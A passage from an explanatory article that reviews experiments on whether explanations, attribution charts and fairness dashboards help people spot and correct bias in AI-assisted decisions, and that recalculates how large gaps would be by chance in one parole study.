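- 27 people also saw figures on the model's accuracy.
- 28 people saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates.

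People with the most detail agreed with 82.6% of the model's predictions, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also trusted the model more than people with the least detail did. On a scale from 1 to 7, people with the least detail rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9, while both other groups rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, bias in general and ethics did not differ significantly.

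In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people given the least detail mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. But none of the 83 participants fully identified the rule. Three were partly right, including some who correctly named race but also named family income, which the model ignored.

Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have shown that only race and gender mattered to the model. Their experiment therefore tests the effect of persuasive details rather than explanations that show what drove the model's decisions. The details were accurate, unlike some of the misleading explanations in earlier experiments, but they had almost nothing to do with how the model decided. For example, the profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide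 that the model predicted every Black man would fail. In the bail experiment, by contrast, few of the law students who read a discriminatory model's actual rules trusted it.

Goyal and colleagues did use honest attributions. They asked 350 people to predict, with a model's help, whether loan applicants would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers invented each applicant's gender so that women were less likely to have repaid. One version of the model used gender. The other used the applicant's university instead, and counted attendance at a women's college against the applicant. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each fact about the applicant had contributed to the prediction.

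The charts made people more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when it used gender, but made no clear difference when it used the university. The chart was equally accurate in both cases, but people could see discrimination in a bar beside a college's name only if they knew that the college was for women and made the connection. Some participants instead took the bar as a judgement of the college, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

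The researchers later told participants that the model approved women much less often than men and showed some of them how closely each university was associated with women. People who saw the charts then rated the university-based model as less fair. They had been missing facts about universities and approval rates, which an attribution for a single applicant doesn't contain.

Statistics about groups provide some of these facts directly. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard for checking a program that suggests vacancies to candidates. The dashboard scored groups on four measures of fairness. One measure divides the rate at which a group receives suggestions by the rate for the most favoured group. A result below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The result would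 be 0.45 for the lender who approves 31% of one ethnic group and 69% of the other.

The participants chose an attribute, such as age or gender, and named the group that suffered the most bias.

| Answer | People (out of 70) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct group | 42 | 60% |
| Unclear, usually because they named the attribute and not the group | 14 | 20% |
| Wrong, too vague or "I don't know" | 14 | 20% |

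With a sample this small, the true success rate could be from about 48% to 71%. Still, 60% is much better than the result of the bar exam experiment, where nobody identified the rule. That task was harder, though, because people had to work out how the program produced its results, while the dashboard users only had to find the group with the worst results.

Participants could find the right group without understanding the measures well. Their median score on a test of how the dashboard and its measures worked was 40% before they used it and 43% afterwards. Neither these scores nor participants' own ratings of their understanding predicted who would find the right group. People who spent longer on the task did better, and successful participants were somewhat younger. HR employees did no better than job seekers.

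People who already knew about fairness measures tended to be more confident that they understood the dashboard, but their test scores were hardly better. Verheyden and colleagues warn that such people may make mistakes on harder tasks, such as deciding which measure should count most. Participants also had to investigate which other attributes might have contributed to a bias, but only ten used the page designed for this, a diagram of how the attributes were related.

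The candidates were artificial, the researchers had planted the biases, and nobody attempted the task without the dashboard. The study therefore shows that people can often spot a disadvantage on a dashboard, but it does not show how much better they do with group statistics than with explanations of single decisions.

### Noticing bias but following it anyway

Goyal and colleagues also measured whether people made fairer decisions. At each stage, participants judged five women and five men. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay, so its approval rate for women was two thirds of its rate for men. A participant who followed the model but approved one more woman would have approved women and men at the same rate.

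People's decisions were more equal than the model's in every condition, but adding attribution charts made those decisions less equal. The table shows the effect of adding a chart, before participants were told about the bias.

| | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising that the model was unfair | More likely | No clear change |
| Approving women | Less likely | Less likely |
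| Equality of approval rates | Worse | Worse |

When the model used gender, the charts helped people see the bias but also made them more likely to go along with it. Some participants wrote that they were trying to ignore gender. Others deferred to the model even after learning that it was biased, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people justify unfair predictions to themselves. They cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues, in which people who had seen explanations from a biased model kept making more unfair decisions after they lost access to the model.

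The charts also made people's predictions more accurate, probably because the researchers had made women in the data less likely to repay, so anyone who approved fewer women would tend to be right more often. Measuring only accuracy would have made these explanations look like a success.

After people with charts were told about the bias, they approved more women, and when the model used the university, their approval rates became significantly more equal. But people who had both the charts and the information about bias did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither, so the information seems mainly to have undone the harm from the charts.

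### Overriding the wrong cases

Equal approval rates don't show whether people approved the right applicants. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) examined this with 600 online participants, who read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They earned a small bonus for each right answer. An AI system gave a recommendation for each biography and was right about eight of them. Its six mistakes all followed gender stereotypes. It labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

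One group saw no explanations. The other two groups each saw words highlighted by a different model, but both models made the same 14 recommendations. One model relied on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering".

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
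|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating (1–5) | – | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gap between women and men in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |

People thought the model that used gendered words was much less fair, even though both models made the same recommendations and the same stereotyped mistakes. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a university article about the study, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the highlighted words were gendered. Across both groups that saw explanations, people who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest.

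But suspicious people were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. They rejected more of both the wrong and the right ones, in about the same proportion. None of the differences in accuracy between the groups was statistically significant. The link between ratings and overrides is only a correlation. Participants rated the model after finishing, so some may have called it unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

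Gendered highlights still halved the gap in how often women and men professors were mistaken for teachers. This can happen even if people override the AI's recommendations at random, without reading the biographies. The AI called three of the four women professors teachers and correctly identified all three men professors, so random overrides would, on average, reduce the errors about women and add errors about men.

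| Recommendations overridden | Women professors called teachers | Men professors called teachers | Gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 0% | 75 points | 57% |
| 30% | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |

Overriding half of the recommendations amounts to tossing a coin, which is perfectly fair by this measure but useless for telling professors from teachers. The participants did better than that, but their smaller gap also came from shifting errors from women to men. Compared with people who saw no explanations, those who saw gendered words mistook fewer women professors and more men professors for teachers.

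Some people might still prefer that result because women bear less of the burden of the AI's mistakes. Others would say that wrongly passing over a man doesn't make up for wrongly passing over a woman. Schoeffer and colleagues advise researchers to distinguish people who correct an AI's mistakes from people who merely make different ones.

The job-related highlights are more worrying. They accurately described a model that made the same stereotyped mistakes, but they looked reasonable, so people deferred to the model more and the gap widened. An officer who overrides a model only when she sees a suspicious word highlighted will trust any biased model whose highlights contain no such words.

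### A gap that shrinks by itself

The parole experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* seems to show that explanations help people decide more fairly. Its 48 participants decided whether to release prisoners, half of whom had gone on to reoffend. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The order of the three conditions varied.

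For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference between the share of correct decisions about Black prisoners and the share about white prisoners, regardless of which was higher. The average difference fell from 26.6 percentage points to 16.7 when participants saw recommendations, and to 11.1 when they also saw charts. The researchers concluded that the charts had made people fairer.

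However, this measure shrinks as people make more decisions, even if nobody is biased. An unbiased person who judges four prisoners of each race might happen to be right about three from one group and two from the other, which counts as a gap of 25 points. Because the measure ignores which group the gap favors, these chance gaps don't cancel out across participants. They do get smaller as each person judges more prisoners.

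The following calculation, which is original here and does not come from the paper, estimates how large the gap would be from luck alone. Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. Suppose that each decision has a 60% chance of being right, whatever the prisoner's race. The chance of being right about exactly k of n prisoners is then

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ

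In the condition without AI, each person judged four prisoners of each race.

| Right out of 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.6% | 15.4% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 13.0% |

The average gap comes from taking every possible pair of results, i right for one race and j for the other, and weighting the difference by how likely the pair is:

average gap = sum of |i − j| × P(i) × P(j), divided by n

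For four prisoners of each race, the results differ by an average of 1.07 prisoners, or 26.7 percentage points. The figures below use the same calculation for the other conditions. They apply equally to women and men, because each person also judged equal numbers of both.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per group | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Gap expected from chance | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |
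| Reported gap by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Reported gap by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

Every reported gap is about as large as chance would produce, or slightly smaller. Smaller gaps are not surprising, because the calculation assumes that all prisoners are equally hard to judge. If some are easier to judge than others, chance would produce smaller gaps than the calculation predicts.

The fall's statistical significance doesn't rule out chance as its cause. With 48 people, the fall of 13 points expected from chance would be more than three times its standard error, so it would usually be significant in a test that ignored the unequal numbers of decisions.

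Before the experiment, the researchers checked for this problem by running a simulation with artificial data, and found that the unequal numbers made no significant difference. The paper describes the simulation only briefly, and the result is hard to reconcile with the calculation above.

Other details suggest that the charts did little. The charts showed only racial bias, yet the gap between women and men shrank by almost as much as the racial gap. Both gaps had already narrowed when people saw recommendations without charts. The researchers generated the charts with random numbers and paired them with recommendations that were right half the time. This let them control how much bias people saw, but it meant that the charts, like placebo explanations, contained no information about the recommendations beside them. At most, the charts could remind people that an AI might be biased. When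 asked about the charts, participants identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

The study reports another benefit that may have a similar cause. The average share of each person's refusals that were correct rose from 45% when people worked alone to 63% with charts. But half of the prisoners had reoffended and people were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all the refusals they made alone must have been correct. The average could be 45% if people who refused nobody were counted as 0%. Fewer people would refuse nobody in 32 decisions than in 8, so this average would rise even if the charts had no effect.

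The experiment therefore doesn't show that the charts made decisions fairer, although it doesn't rule that out. The researchers could test this better with their existing data. They could draw eight decisions at random from each participant's results in the two longer conditions, with the same balance of race, sex and reoffending as in the shortest one, and recalculate the gaps. If people were fairer with the charts, their gaps should still be smaller.
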